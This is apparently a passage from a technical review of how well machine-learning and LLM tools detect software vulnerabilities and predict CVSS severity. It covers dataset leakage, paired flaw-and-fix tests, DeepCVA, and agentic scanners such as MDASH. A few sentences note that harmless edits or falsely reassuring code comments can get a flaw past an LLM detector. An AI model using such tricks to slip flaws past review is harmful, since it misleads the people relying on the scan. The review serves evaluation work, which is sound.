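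Random splitting leaks answers in a less obvious way. If a commit fixes the same mistake in five functions, a random split can put three of them in the training set and two in the test set. It can also put the repaired version of a function in the training set and the older, flawed version in the test set, although a team checking its current code would not yet have the fix.

### The same model on cleaner data

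Ding and colleagues built a dataset, PrimeVul, to remove these problems. They merged four existing datasets, including BigVul, and dropped all duplicates. They labelled a function vulnerable only if it met one of two rules. The first required it to be the only function that a security commit changed. The second required the description in the National Vulnerability Database to name either the function or a file in which it was the only function changed. In hand-checked samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% from the second were right. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. The oldest 80% are for training and the newest 10% for testing, and functions from the same commit stay in the same split.

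The researchers trained StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, on each dataset and tested it:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 96.2% | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 97.1% | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 97.0% | 18.1% |

StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul, while its accuracy rose slightly. Labelling every function in the PrimeVul test set safe would have given 97.3% accuracy, which is higher than StarCoder2 scored in either test. PrimeVul's lower share of vulnerable functions explains only a small part of the fall in F1, because StarCoder2 would still have scored about 56% on PrimeVul if it had kept its recall and false-positive rate from BigVul. Training on the cleaner data recovered some of the loss, but F1 remained far below the BigVul score.

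Since F1 doesn't show the trade-off between false alarms and misses, Ding and colleagues also measured how many vulnerabilities a model misses with its threshold set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. StarCoder2 missed 90%. In a program with 10,000 functions, 50 of them vulnerable, it would correctly flag about 5 and falsely flag up to 50.

The team tried several remedies on a smaller model, UniXcoder. Penalising missed vulnerabilities up to 40 times more heavily during training raised F1 by a few points, but the model still missed around 90% of vulnerabilities at the fixed false-positive rate. Training the model to separate its internal representations of vulnerable and safe functions did no better.

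### Verdicts that change when behaviour does not

Renaming a variable or adding a comment does not change what an attacker can do with a function. Risse and Böhme used this fact to test six classifiers, five of them from the public leaderboard for the Devign data. They prepared 11 edits that do not change a function's behaviour, such as renaming the function, reordering its parameters, inserting code that never runs, or pasting in code from the training set as a comment. They measured how much each edit lowered accuracy on the test set.

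Accuracy fell by an average of only 2.5 points, from about 66%. Extra white space and new names made little difference, but other edits lowered some classifiers' accuracy much more. Adding an empty function and a call to it lowered accuracy by between 2 and 18 points, and reordering parameters lowered it by between 2 and 11. These figures understate how many verdicts changed, because verdicts that became correct offset those that became wrong.

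Whether code is vulnerable depends on what it does, so if a tool changes its verdict after an edit that leaves the code's behaviour the same, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. This is a problem whatever the tool's average score. If the tool changes its verdict on 10 of 100 functions after such edits, it has made at least 10 errors in 200 verdicts, and a team can establish this without knowing which functions are vulnerable. In everyday use, a finding could disappear because someone tidied the file, and the team might record the flaw as fixed. Someone who wanted to get a flaw past the tool could keep making harmless edits until the tool stopped flagging it. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, since a tool that flags everything never changes its verdict.

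Risse and Böhme found that adding edited functions to the training set restored about 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign when the test used the same edit. When the test used a different edit, the average loss grew from 2.5 points to 3.2. The classifiers had learned to ignore the edit they were trained on, but they still relied on other features unrelated to the flaw.

### Telling a flaw from its fix

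But an edit that removes the vulnerability should change the verdict. Risse and Böhme collected the repaired versions of the vulnerable functions in Devign and tested the same six classifiers on the pairs. Average accuracy dropped from 66% to 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Training on pairs instead raised accuracy on the pairs to 60%, but those classifiers scored only 56% on the ordinary test.

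Wrong labels lower the score that a perfect tool would get on this test. If the "vulnerable" half of a pair was never vulnerable, a perfect tool would classify both halves as safe, and one of those answers would count as wrong. Ding and colleagues accepted only 36% of the "vulnerable" labels in these pairs. On that estimate, a perfect tool would score 68%, so label errors do not explain a score of 43%.

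PrimeVul provides cleaner pairs of flawed and fixed code, in which the two versions share at least 80% of their text. A model gets credit for a pair only if it flags the flawed version and clears the fixed one. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 got 2.3% of pairs right and cleared both versions in 88%. GPT-4, told to reason step by step, got 12.9% right and flagged both versions in 54%. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a test on another set of pairs in which LineVul had an F1 score of 64% but got 2% of pairs right.

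Classifiers that could not recognise a fix may have scored well on ordinary tests by relying on word frequencies. Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier that saw only how often each word occurred in a function, not the order of the words. Training took 30 minutes on a laptop. The classifier's F1 was 86% on BigVul, ten points below the best published result, and 62% on Devign, against a best of 68%. Word counts cannot show whether a check comes before or after the operation it is meant to protect. The experiment therefore shows that a classifier can score highly on these datasets without finding any vulnerabilities, though it does not prove that the leading classifiers used the same shortcut. The shortcut was much less effective on DiverseVul, a newer dataset, where word counts gave an F1 of 11%, against 48% for the best model.

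### Functions without their surroundings

Many of these tests also present a function whose text alone, like that of the TensorFlow Lite function, is not enough to show whether it is vulnerable. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers from leading venues between 2020 and 2024 and found that in 88% of them, models had to judge single functions. To see how often a function can be judged on its own, two of the researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 each from BigVul, Devign and DiverseVul. They accepted 151 as truly vulnerable, and all 151 required information from outside the function to judge.

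Usually that information was what another function does or what values the callers pass in. Less often it was a global setting, the size of a data type or the system the program runs on. The problem also affects functions labelled safe. For 82 of 90 of these, the researchers could invent a context that would make the function vulnerable.

This was a demanding standard. Under it, even the shop's lookup function is not certain to be vulnerable, because some other file might clean the customer's name first. A good reviewer would flag the function anyway, and would usually be right. A model may likewise still learn something from a single function, but a benchmark that marks verdicts on single functions as right or wrong partly measures guesswork about the missing code.

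### Current LLMs on paired tests

Cichoń and Dmitruk, who work at the company Striga, published the broadest recent test in September 2026. They gave seven models the same prompt, asked for each verdict three times and took the majority. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On 200 pairs from PrimeVul, Grok was right on 18%, Qwen3-8B on 17%, Claude on 9% and GPT-5.2 on 8%. GPT-4's 2024 score of 12.9% falls in the middle of that range, although the prompts were different.

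The researchers also pooled pairs from several sources into a new set and tested the models on 1,000 of them. Someone had confirmed the flaw in half of these pairs by running the code. The last two rows of the table show what simple rules would score.

| | Right on both | Flagged both | Cleared both | Wrong way round | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 53% | 27% | 2% | 63% |
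| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 82% | 5% | 2% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 53% | 18% | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 44% | 24% | 11% | 59% |
| Coin flip | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Flag everything | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 67% |

GPT-5.2 has the same F1 as a rule that flags everything. Across six sets of pairs and seven models, F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both versions (0.86) but barely with the share it classified correctly (0.16). On a test set where half the code is vulnerable, a model can raise its F1 just by flagging more code.

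The share of pairs a model gets right is misleading on its own, because a coin flip matches or beats every model on this measure but gets just as many pairs the wrong way round. Claude was right on 18% of pairs and reversed 2%, so when it gave the two versions different verdicts, it was right nine times out of ten. Qwen3-8B was right about two times in three. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore subtract the reversed pairs from the correct ones, which gives zero for any model that answers without regard to the flaw. Averaged over the six sets, the result was 11 points for Claude and Grok, 9 for Qwen3-8B and 6 for GPT-5.2. Of the 68 models in the study, most of them small open ones, 37 had scores on the pooled set that were indistinguishable from zero.

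The most useful measure for a developer may be how often a model clears a function once its flaw is fixed. Claude flagged the flawed version in 71% of the pooled pairs, and in a quarter of those cases it cleared the fixed version. Grok cleared the fixed version in about a third of the pairs it had flagged, and GPT-5.2 in about an eighth. A developer who fixes a real flaw and rescans the function with the same model will therefore usually get the same warning again, so repeating the scan is a poor way to check a fix, at least if the model sees only the function.

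To test whether the models lack the information or fail to use it, the researchers fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to the internal activations of 67 open models. They scored it on an easier task, picking the flawed version out of a pair. Since fixes usually add code, choosing the shorter version succeeds in most pairs, so the fairest test uses pairs of nearly equal length. On those, the typical probe was right 78% of the time, and a formula based on word frequencies was right 64% of the time. On the full set of pairs, the verdicts of six of these models were right between 50% and 57% of the time. The models' activations therefore reflect something in the function's text that correlates with the flaw, but their verdicts do not use it. On pairs where the fix removed code, however, the typical probe was right only 55% of the time. It had probably learned to recognise added checks,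 which is useful but is not the same as recognising a vulnerability.

Other tests in 2025 and 2026 gave similar results. Cichoń and Dmitruk list GPT-4o at 19% on JitVul, a 2025 set of pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 22.5% on OpenVul, a 2026 set where a model also has to explain the flaw correctly. In a first trial by Liu and Gao, DeepSeek's chat model was right on 10 of 30 PrimeVul pairs. A pipeline by Wang and Huang (2026) did far better, getting 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right. In it, several LLM steps first write down what the code is supposed to do. No single model given only the function has scored nearly as high. If others can reproduce that result, it suggests that a statement of the intended behaviour provides much of the information missing from the function alone.

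### Which failures have lasted

The failure that Risse and Böhme found in 2023 has persisted. In the 2026 study, 64 of the 68 models gave the two versions of a function the same verdict more often than chance would produce, so their verdicts depended mainly on the text that the versions share. Larger and more expensive models were not reliably better at telling the versions apart. Seven open models that their developers had tuned for security work all scored close to zero after the subtraction. On OpenVul, however, a small model trained by reinforcement learning reached 21%, close to the score of the best large model there.

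The main error has shifted from missed vulnerabilities to false alarms. StarCoder2 cleared both versions of nearly every pair, so in use it would have missed almost every vulnerability. GPT-5.2 flagged both versions of most pairs, so it would miss fewer but raise a great many false alarms. The stronger LLMs also rarely flag the fixed version while clearing the vulnerable one, whereas GPT-4 did so in 8% of PrimeVul pairs.

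Wrong labels now do less harm, partly because datasets are cleaner and partly because a prompted LLM has not learned from the benchmark's labels. Leaks now take a different form, in which models may have seen the fixes in training, since four of the five published sets of pairs are older than every model in the 2026 study. The models scored low despite this possible advantage.

There is less evidence on how harmless edits affect LLMs than on how they affect the older classifiers. Liu and Gao cite work from 2024 in which small changes that preserved the code's behaviour altered LLMs' verdicts. Findings on code comments conflict. In one study, comments falsely claiming that code was safe caused LLM detectors to miss flaws, while another study, with 100 samples, found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on the leading models. A team can easily test its own tool by renaming a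 few variables and scanning the code again.

These figures apply only to the models and prompts the researchers used. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried only one prompt, tested only C and C++, and did not measure how well human experts do on the same pairs. Models released since then may do better.

### From one function to a whole project

A paired test measures whether a model responds to the few lines that distinguish flawed code from its fixed version. That ability matters for checking patches and reviewing small changes, but it matters less for a first search through a large program, where most safe functions are easier to recognise as safe than a newly fixed one.

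The tests also withhold the rest of the repository and the running program, both of which an agent can use. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that results on single functions may not reflect how many flaws a tool finds in a whole project, how many false alarms it raises or what it costs to run. Access to the project could make a weak model look much better. However, the tool must then decide for itself which of many thousands of functions to examine and which parts of the surrounding code matter, and it can get either decision wrong.

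## Tests of automatic severity assessment

After a tool finds a flaw, the team still has to work out how serious it is. Most research on automating this step tries to predict CVSS scores. Models do fairly well when given an expert's description of the flaw, but much worse when given only newly committed code. Experts often disagree about the right score, so a model's measured accuracy depends partly on whose scores the researchers used.

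### What CVSS asks and how the answers become a score

FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, divides the system into three groups of metrics. The Base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and wherever the software runs, and it produces the familiar score from 0 to 10. In version 3.1 an assessor settles eight Base metrics, and most of the possible answers have a fixed weight:

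| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | From where can an attacker reach the flaw? | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
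| User interaction | Does another person have to do something, such as open a page? | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Scope | Can the damage reach beyond the flawed component? | Unchanged or changed |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (three metrics) | How much can the attacker read, alter or put out of action? | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The full set of answers is called the vector. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, from the US standards institute that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), turns it into two subscores. If the scope is unchanged, they are

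exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)),

where "vector" is the weight for the attack vector and C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The Base score is the sum of the two, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. (A flaw with no impact scores 0, and a changed scope has its own formula and slightly different weights for privileges.)

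Suppose the bad query in the online shop lets any visitor read, alter and delete everything in the database. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89 and impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) = 5.87. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to a score of 9.8. Scores of 9.0 and above are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 are high and 4.0 to 6.9 are medium.

If the attack works only while a nightly backup is running, its complexity is high. Exploitability then falls to 2.22 and the score to 8.1, which moves the flaw from critical to high. If the attacker instead needed an ordinary login, the score would be 8.8, and with an administrator's login it would be 7.2. Changing any one of the first four answers takes this flaw out of the critical tier, so a model can get seven of the eight metrics right and still put a flaw in the wrong tier.

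### Predicting scores from written reports

Researchers have mostly trained models on the short descriptions in CVE records, using the scores that NVD analysts assigned as the correct answers. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), Dixit, Dong and Li trained models on records from 2022 and 2023 and tested them on 36,325 records from 2024. They split the records by date because many descriptions are near-copies of one another.

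The study's best model was Phi-3.5-mini, a small LLM fine-tuned for this task. It predicted the right severity tier for 69.9% of the flaws and the whole vector for 48.8%. A much simpler model based on word frequencies reached 67.1% and 44.1%.

In another 25.5% of cases, Phi got only one metric wrong, most often the privileges required. For example, the description of CVE-2024-0003 mentions a malicious user and an administrative service. NVD's analysts apparently inferred that the attacker needed high privileges and scored the flaw 7.2. Phi rated the privileges required as none, which gave a score of 9.8. Dixit and colleagues consider Phi's rating reasonable, given how little detail the description gives.

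The vocabulary of these descriptions also changes as new products and attacks appear. To handle this, Le trained models on parts of words as well as whole words, so that they could still get some information from unfamiliar terms.

Since April 2026, NIST has scored only the CVEs it considers a priority, which has made such predictions more useful to people who install other companies' software. But they are of little use to the developer who wrote the flaw, because reports usually come after the fix. Le and Babar (2022), in *On the Use of Fine-grained Vulnerable Code Statements for Software Vulnerability Assessment*, put the average delay at 146 days.

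Bug trackers and mailing lists have information about vulnerabilities before NVD scores them. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, collected early reports of 5,581 vulnerabilities, written on average 38 days before NVD published a score. A model trained on NVD's polished descriptions was off by an average of 0.89 points when tested on such descriptions and 1.31 points on the early reports. Their own system, which first removes irrelevant sentences and was trained partly on early reports, cut the error to 0.72. It still needs a report to work from, so it can assess a vulnerability only after someone has noticed the problem.

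### DeepCVA: scoring a commit

*DeepCVA* (Le et al., 2021) was the first attempt to predict CVSS metrics from a commit. The model takes in the lines the commit deleted, the lines it added, and the context of each. The context is the smallest block that encloses the change, such as a loop, a method or a class. If a developer changed only the line with the shop's query, the context would be the lookup function around it.

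A single network takes in all four pieces. It picks out patterns in runs of one, three and five tokens, processes them in order, and gives more weight to those that help the prediction. It then produces one list of numbers describing the commit. Seven small output layers use this list to predict the overall severity level and the six metrics of CVSS version 2, an older scheme with slightly different questions.

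During training, errors on all seven tasks adjust the shared network. The researchers expected this to help because the metrics are related. For example, an SQL injection is usually both easy to exploit and damaging to confidentiality.

For training data, the team started from 13,310 commits that fixed vulnerabilities and kept those in Java projects. For each fix, they looked up which earlier commit had last changed the lines it altered. This identified 1,229 commits as the source of 542 vulnerabilities in 246 projects. Two researchers checked a sample of 293 and judged that 85% had been identified correctly.

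The team tested the model only on commits later than those it had learned from. They sorted the commits by date into 12 equal groups, trained the model on the first, tuned it on the second and tested it on the third. They then added the second group to the training data, tuned on the third and tested on the fourth, and continued this way until they had completed ten rounds.

The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than chance and −1 for predictions that are always wrong. For two classes, such as "severe" and "not severe", it is

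MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)),

where TP and TN count the flaws correctly called severe and not severe, and FP and FN count those wrongly called severe and not severe. Take 100 flaws, 10 of them severe. A model that calls none of them severe is 90% accurate, but its MCC is 0 by convention. A model that calls ten of them severe and is right about four is only 88% accurate, but its MCC is 0.33.

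These are DeepCVA's results, next to the best of the simpler models on each task:

| Task | DeepCVA (MCC) | Best simpler model (MCC) |
|---|---|---|
| Access vector | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Access complexity | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Authentication | 0.352 | 0.282 |
| Confidentiality | 0.268 | 0.241 |
| Integrity | 0.250 | 0.176 |
| Availability | 0.273 | 0.192 |
| Severity | 0.213 | 0.153 |

DeepCVA averaged 0.247, 38% higher than the best simpler model's 0.179. That is still low, below the score of the hypothetical model that was right about four in ten severe flaws. Performance was worst on the access vector, where one answer is far more common than the others.

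Sharing one network raised the average MCC by 24.4% compared with training a separate model for each task, and including the context raised it by 14.8%. All the training and tuning for the shared network, repeated ten times in each round, took two and a half hours, 6.3 times faster than for seven separate models. A team could easily retrain such a model as its code changed, so accuracy is a much bigger obstacle than training time.

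Some of the errors came from very large commits. One in Apache Spark, a data-processing system, added 1,820 lines across 29 files, and the flaw was in a single line. The model also made errors when a flaw depended on an outside library that rarely appeared in its training data. DeepCVA assumes that the commit is vulnerable, so if a detection tool raises a false alarm, DeepCVA will give the harmless commit a severity too.

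### Which lines of code help

Knowing where in the code a flaw is might make it easier to assess. Le and Babar tested this on 1,782 Java functions affected by 429 vulnerabilities. They treated the lines that a fix deleted as the vulnerable ones, about 15% of an average function, and trained models on different parts of the code:

| Input | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| Vulnerable lines only | 0.59 |
| All the other lines | 0.55 |
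| An equal number of other lines, chosen at random | 0.28 |
| The whole function | 0.64 |

Vulnerable code was far more informative per line than the other code for assessing severity, but the model performed best when given the whole function. Marking the vulnerable lines within the function brought no significant further gain. A tool that flags a function without locating the flaw may therefore be enough for severity assessment.

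The MCC of 0.64 is not comparable with DeepCVA's 0.247. Le and Babar split their functions at random, which can leak answers, as in the detection benchmarks, because each vulnerability affected about four functions on average, all with the same CVSS labels. This leakage may also explain why the model did almost as well when given lines without the flaw as when given lines with it, since it could have recognised the project or the particular fix. A time-ordered test would probably give a much lower MCC.

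### LLMs as scorers

The largest test of general-purpose LLMs used written descriptions, not code. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) gave six models more than 31,000 CVE descriptions and two worked examples, and asked them for the eight metrics. GPT-5, now an older model, did best overall. The table compares it with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

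| Metric | Most common answer | GPT-5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | 72.7% | 88.0% | 15.3 |
| Attack complexity | 83.9% | 84.7% | 0.8 |
| Privileges required | 49.5% | 71.6% | 22.1 |
| User interaction | 63.3% | 89.0% | 25.7 |
| Scope | 67.8% | 76.7% | 8.8 |
| Confidentiality | 45.4% | 76.1% | 30.7 |
| Integrity | 37.3% | 78.1% | 40.8 |
| Availability | 39.7% | 68.0% | 28.3 |

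GPT-5 scored 85% on attack complexity, the metric that lowered the rating of the shop's flaw from critical to high. That score shows almost no skill, because answering "low" every time does nearly as well. Its 78% on integrity shows much more skill.

The models also tended to fail on the same flaws. All six got availability wrong for 28.7% of the CVEs, and training another model to combine their answers raised average accuracy only from 78.6% to 79.5%. Jafarikhah and colleagues attributed much of this to descriptions that leave out necessary facts. They also found that accuracy rose sharply when they included the CVE number in the prompt, because the models could then recall the published score. Tests of LLMs on known flaws therefore have to exclude such clues.

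An LLM's severity score can contradict the vector it gives for the same flaw. When Dixit and colleagues prompted Phi-3.5-mini without training it for the task, its score matched its vector in only 3.4% of cases, and it rated 62% of flaws critical when the true share was 13%. Calculating the severity tier from the vector raised accuracy from 21% to 44%, but this approach works only if the metrics in the vector are reasonably accurate. In DeepCVA, calculating severity from the other six predictions lowered the MCC for severity by 17.4%, probably because the errors added up.

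Ma and colleagues built a system in which an LLM must cite the sentences that support its answers on attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction. A reviewer can check those sentences faster than a severity score of 9.8 given without evidence.

There is less evidence on LLMs that score code directly. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) tested such models on C and C++ code, with examples in the prompt. Medium-sized models that a company can run on its own machines, such as CodeLlama2-7B, performed nearly as well as the cloud models. This matters to firms that don't want to send unpatched code to an outside service, but it doesn't show that either kind of model is accurate enough to rely on.

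### How far human scorers agree

All these tests use a human's score as the correct answer. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS professionally and found that they rated attack vector, user interaction and scope inconsistently, even for common types of flaw such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. Jafarikhah and colleagues report that 68% of assessors changed their ratings when they rated the same vulnerabilities again.

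Organisations also disagree about severity. Many software vendors, research groups and open-source projects are authorised to issue CVE identifiers and may publish their own severity scores. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared these scores with NVD's. The scores differed for 26,931 (61%) of the 43,997 flaws that both had scored. This probably overstates the disagreement, because NVD may not add its own score when it accepts the issuer's. If every score that NVD left alone counts as agreement, the share falls to about 37%.

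Even a single organisation can be inconsistent. The researchers found 159 groups of Microsoft flaws that shared the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft gave different vectors within 75 of these groups, and NVD did so within 62. Some of the flaws may have differed in ways the descriptions left out, but a model that reads only the description cannot tell them apart.

Organisations sometimes have good reasons to score the same flaw differently. A company that ships Linux with an extra protection switched on can reasonably give a flaw a lower score than the project that wrote the code. NVD's analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst case when a description lacks key information. Yet vendors that disagreed with NVD tended to score flaws about 1.2 points higher than it did, while researchers who disagreed tended to score them about 1.1 points lower.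 Agreement has improved since 2025.

### What accuracy means when the reference varies

If two competent assessors agree on 70% of flaws, a model that matches one of them 70% of the time may be as good as the other. NVD and the issuing organisation agree on the score for between 39% and 63% of flaws, according to Zhang and colleagues' figures. In Dixit and colleagues' study, the model matched the whole vector for 48.8% of flaws, which looks less poor by comparison. The two studies covered different flaws, and the model had to match all eight answers, which is a stricter test than matching the score.

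A model that accurately predicts NVD's severity scores may not judge severity as well as an expert, because it trained on NVD's past scores and may have learned NVD's habits. Zhang and colleagues found that the accuracy of a model trained on one organisation's scores can drop by 40% on another's. High accuracy on such a test shows that a model can imitate a particular scorer, which is useful only if the team would have made the same judgements.

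A team can build a better benchmark from past flaws in its own code. Two engineers could separately score a few dozen of them, and the team could then compare the model's scores with each engineer's, metric by metric. If the engineers agree on the attack vector but not on complexity, the model's errors on the attack vector are more worrying than its errors on complexity.

Experts disagree about some parts of a severity assessment, but other parts have definite answers. One example is whether a visitor must log in to reach the shop's search box. A model that gets this wrong has made an error, even if NVD would have given the same answer.

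### Why the rare severe flaws matter most

Overall accuracy also hides which flaws a model misjudges. Dixit and colleagues used their word-frequency model in two ways: to predict the severity tier directly, and to predict the eight metrics and calculate the tier from them. Both were right for 67.1% of flaws, but they treated the 4,800 critical ones very differently:

| | Tier predicted directly | Tier calculated from metrics |
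|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws recognised | 51% | 73% |
| Share of "critical" labels that were right | 52% | 45% |

The calculated tiers identified about 1,080 more critical flaws but also wrongly labelled about 2,000 more flaws as critical. That is probably a good trade for most teams, because checking an unnecessary "critical" label takes some time, while a critical flaw labelled "medium" may wait for months. The fine-tuned Phi model recognised 77% of critical flaws, but more than half of its "critical" labels were wrong. Dixit and colleagues advise checking a predicted 9.8 before moving the flaw to the front of the queue.

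Rare classes are also the hardest to learn. One class in DeepCVA's data had only 14 examples. Researchers often compensate by repeating rare examples during training, but this doesn't work well for a model with seven tasks, because a commit may belong to a rare class for one task and a common class for another. Fewer than 2% of the flaws in Dixit and colleagues' training data had low severity, and Phi recognised only 11% of such flaws in the test. Its scores for them were off by 2.9 points on average, usually because the description named a dangerous-sounding weakness and the model missed the detail that made the flaw less severe.

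### Severity is not risk

Even a perfectly accurate Base score is not enough to decide what to fix first, because it leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw and how much the affected system matters to the business. Two other groups of CVSS metrics cover part of this. The Temporal group adjusts the score for things that change, such as whether working attack code exists, and the Environmental group adjusts it for a particular user's systems. A model that sees only a commit or a description has neither kind of information, so it would give the shop's query the same 9.8 whether the database held real orders or invented ones for a demonstration.

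## Tests of AI tools on whole software projects

In a whole project, a tool must select which code to examine and find a flaw before a severity score is of any use. In tests on known vulnerabilities, general-purpose coding agents found about 60% to 80% of them, far more than traditional analysers did. On live code, between 9% and 82% of the agents' findings were false, depending on the agent and the programming language. Microsoft reports much better results from a larger system that challenges each finding and then tries to trigger the flaw.

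### How an agent-based scanner works

Microsoft calls its system MDASH, for multi-model agentic scanning harness. More than 100 agents, running on several different models, search a program in five stages, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* sets out:

| Stage | What happens | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | The system indexes the code, maps where outside input enters and studies past commits | Code that is out of scope |
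| Scan | "Auditor" agents follow likely paths through the code and write up suspected flaws | Code with no apparent flaw |
| Validate | "Debater" agents argue for and against each finding | Findings that an attacker could not reach or exploit |
| Merge duplicates | The system groups findings that amount to the same flaw | Repeat reports |
| Prove | An agent builds an input and runs the program on it | Doubt about the flaws it can trigger |

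One vulnerability the system found, CVE-2026-33824, was in the Windows service that negotiates encrypted network connections. When the service reassembled a message that had arrived in pieces, it copied a record containing the address of a block of memory, but not the block itself. Two records then pointed to the same block, and the service released it twice. An attacker with no login could exploit this error with two packets to take over the machine. The faulty logic spans six files, so a tool that reads one file at a time would miss it. The best clue was a correct version of the same kind of copy elsewhere in the code.

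Microsoft uses one leading model for the hardest reasoning, smaller and cheaper models to debate findings in bulk, and a second leading model for an independent view. A finding is more credible if a second model tries and fails to refute it, but less so if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Several agents may describe the same flaw in different words, and one way to group these duplicates is by the patch that would fix them.

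MDASH attempts a proof only "where the bug class admits it". A C program that writes past the end of a buffer is a good candidate, because the tool AddressSanitizer can stop the program at the illegal access. Other real flaws give no such signal. If the online shop shows one customer another customer's orders because nobody wrote a permission check, the program is running as written, and an agent can demonstrate a breach only if someone has stated who may see which orders.

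Timing can also make a flaw hard to prove. Another of MDASH's finds, CVE-2026-33827, does harm only if two operations in the Windows network code overlap within a narrow window, and a flaw like that may not appear in a thousand test runs. An agent also cannot run code that it cannot build or that needs hardware it does not have. So a finding without a proof is unconfirmed, but it may still be real.

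### Recall on known vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues tested 11 tools on whole projects. Five were specialised LLM tools, which use a model inside a fixed procedure, and four were traditional analysers. The other two were general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6). Both models now have successors.

The first test used 265 known vulnerabilities. The 110 in C and C++ were memory leaks (the program never releases memory after using it), uses of freed memory, and uses of pointers that point to nothing. The 155 in Java were resource leaks, three kinds of injection, and path traversal, in which an attacker tricks a program into opening the wrong file. Each tool looked only for the types it supports, and the agents could not search the internet.

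| Tool | C/C++ recall | C/C++ precision | Java recall | Java precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 60% | 40% | 64% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 27% | 82% | 33% |
| CodeQL (traditional) | 14% | 1% | 14% | 10% |
| SpotBugs (traditional) | – | – | 15% | 2% |

These precision figures are probably too low, because the researchers counted a finding in an affected file as false if it did not match the known flaw, and some of those findings may have been other real flaws. The recall figures could be too high, because the models' training data may have included the published vulnerabilities. Li and colleagues read the agents' session logs and found no sign that the agents were relying on CVE records or patches, but that cannot rule it out. The researchers ran each tool only once.

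Most of the specialised tools did badly. Of the two for C and C++, RepoAudit found two of the 110 flaws and KNighter found none. INFERROI, which looks only for resource leaks in Java, found 66% of them. IRIS, which uses an LLM to decide which functions are dangerous and then runs CodeQL, found 31% of the other Java flaws.

Upgrading these tools from their original models to GPT-5.4 improved the precision of some but hardly changed recall. With GPT-5.4, RepoAudit found 2 flaws and Codex found 66. RepoAudit has the model extract paths through the code in a set format and then applies fixed rules to them, so it misses a flaw when the model extracts the path badly. Codex lets the model search the repository freely. How a tool uses its model can therefore matter more than which model it uses.

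### What the agents overlooked

Codex missed 44 of the C and C++ flaws and Claude Code missed 45. In 40 of each agent's misses, it either had not recognised a relevant function or had not examined a place where the program used it. In one Linux file of more than 17,000 lines, a function reserved memory by calling `nlmsg_new` and then returned early without releasing it. Both agents searched the file for functions that reserve memory, but neither identified `nlmsg_new`, which is specific to the Linux kernel. The flaws the agents missed tended to be in larger files.

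Li and colleagues then repeated the test on the 50 memory leaks, this time giving four tools a complete list of each project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory:

| Tool | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 0% | 48% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |

This may be the study's most useful result for a team scanning its own code. The team's developers already know which functions reserve memory, clean user input or check permissions, and they can write the list once and reuse it. The gain may be smaller in practice because a team's list will have gaps and the experiment covered only one type of flaw. The experiment also measured recall but not false alarms.

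Some misses had causes other than unfamiliar functions. In ImageMagick, an image-processing program, Claude Code identified that a function reserved memory at line 2770 and released it at line 2831, and classified the code as safe. But the function could return at line 2785 without releasing the memory.

### False alarms in live code

The second test used current versions of 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, nine in C and C++ and 15 in Java. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities these contain, so the researchers could not measure recall. They counted each tool's findings and estimated the false discovery rate from a total of 6,442 findings, with at most 300 from each tool on each project.

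| Tool | C/C++ findings | Share false | Java findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 22 | 9% | 22 | 32% |
| Claude Code | 54 | 74% | 77 | 82% |
| CodeQL | 6,774 | 86% | 100 | 77% |
| RepoAudit with GPT-5.4 | 453 | 95% | – | – |
| IRIS with GPT-5.4 | – | – | 268 | 79% |

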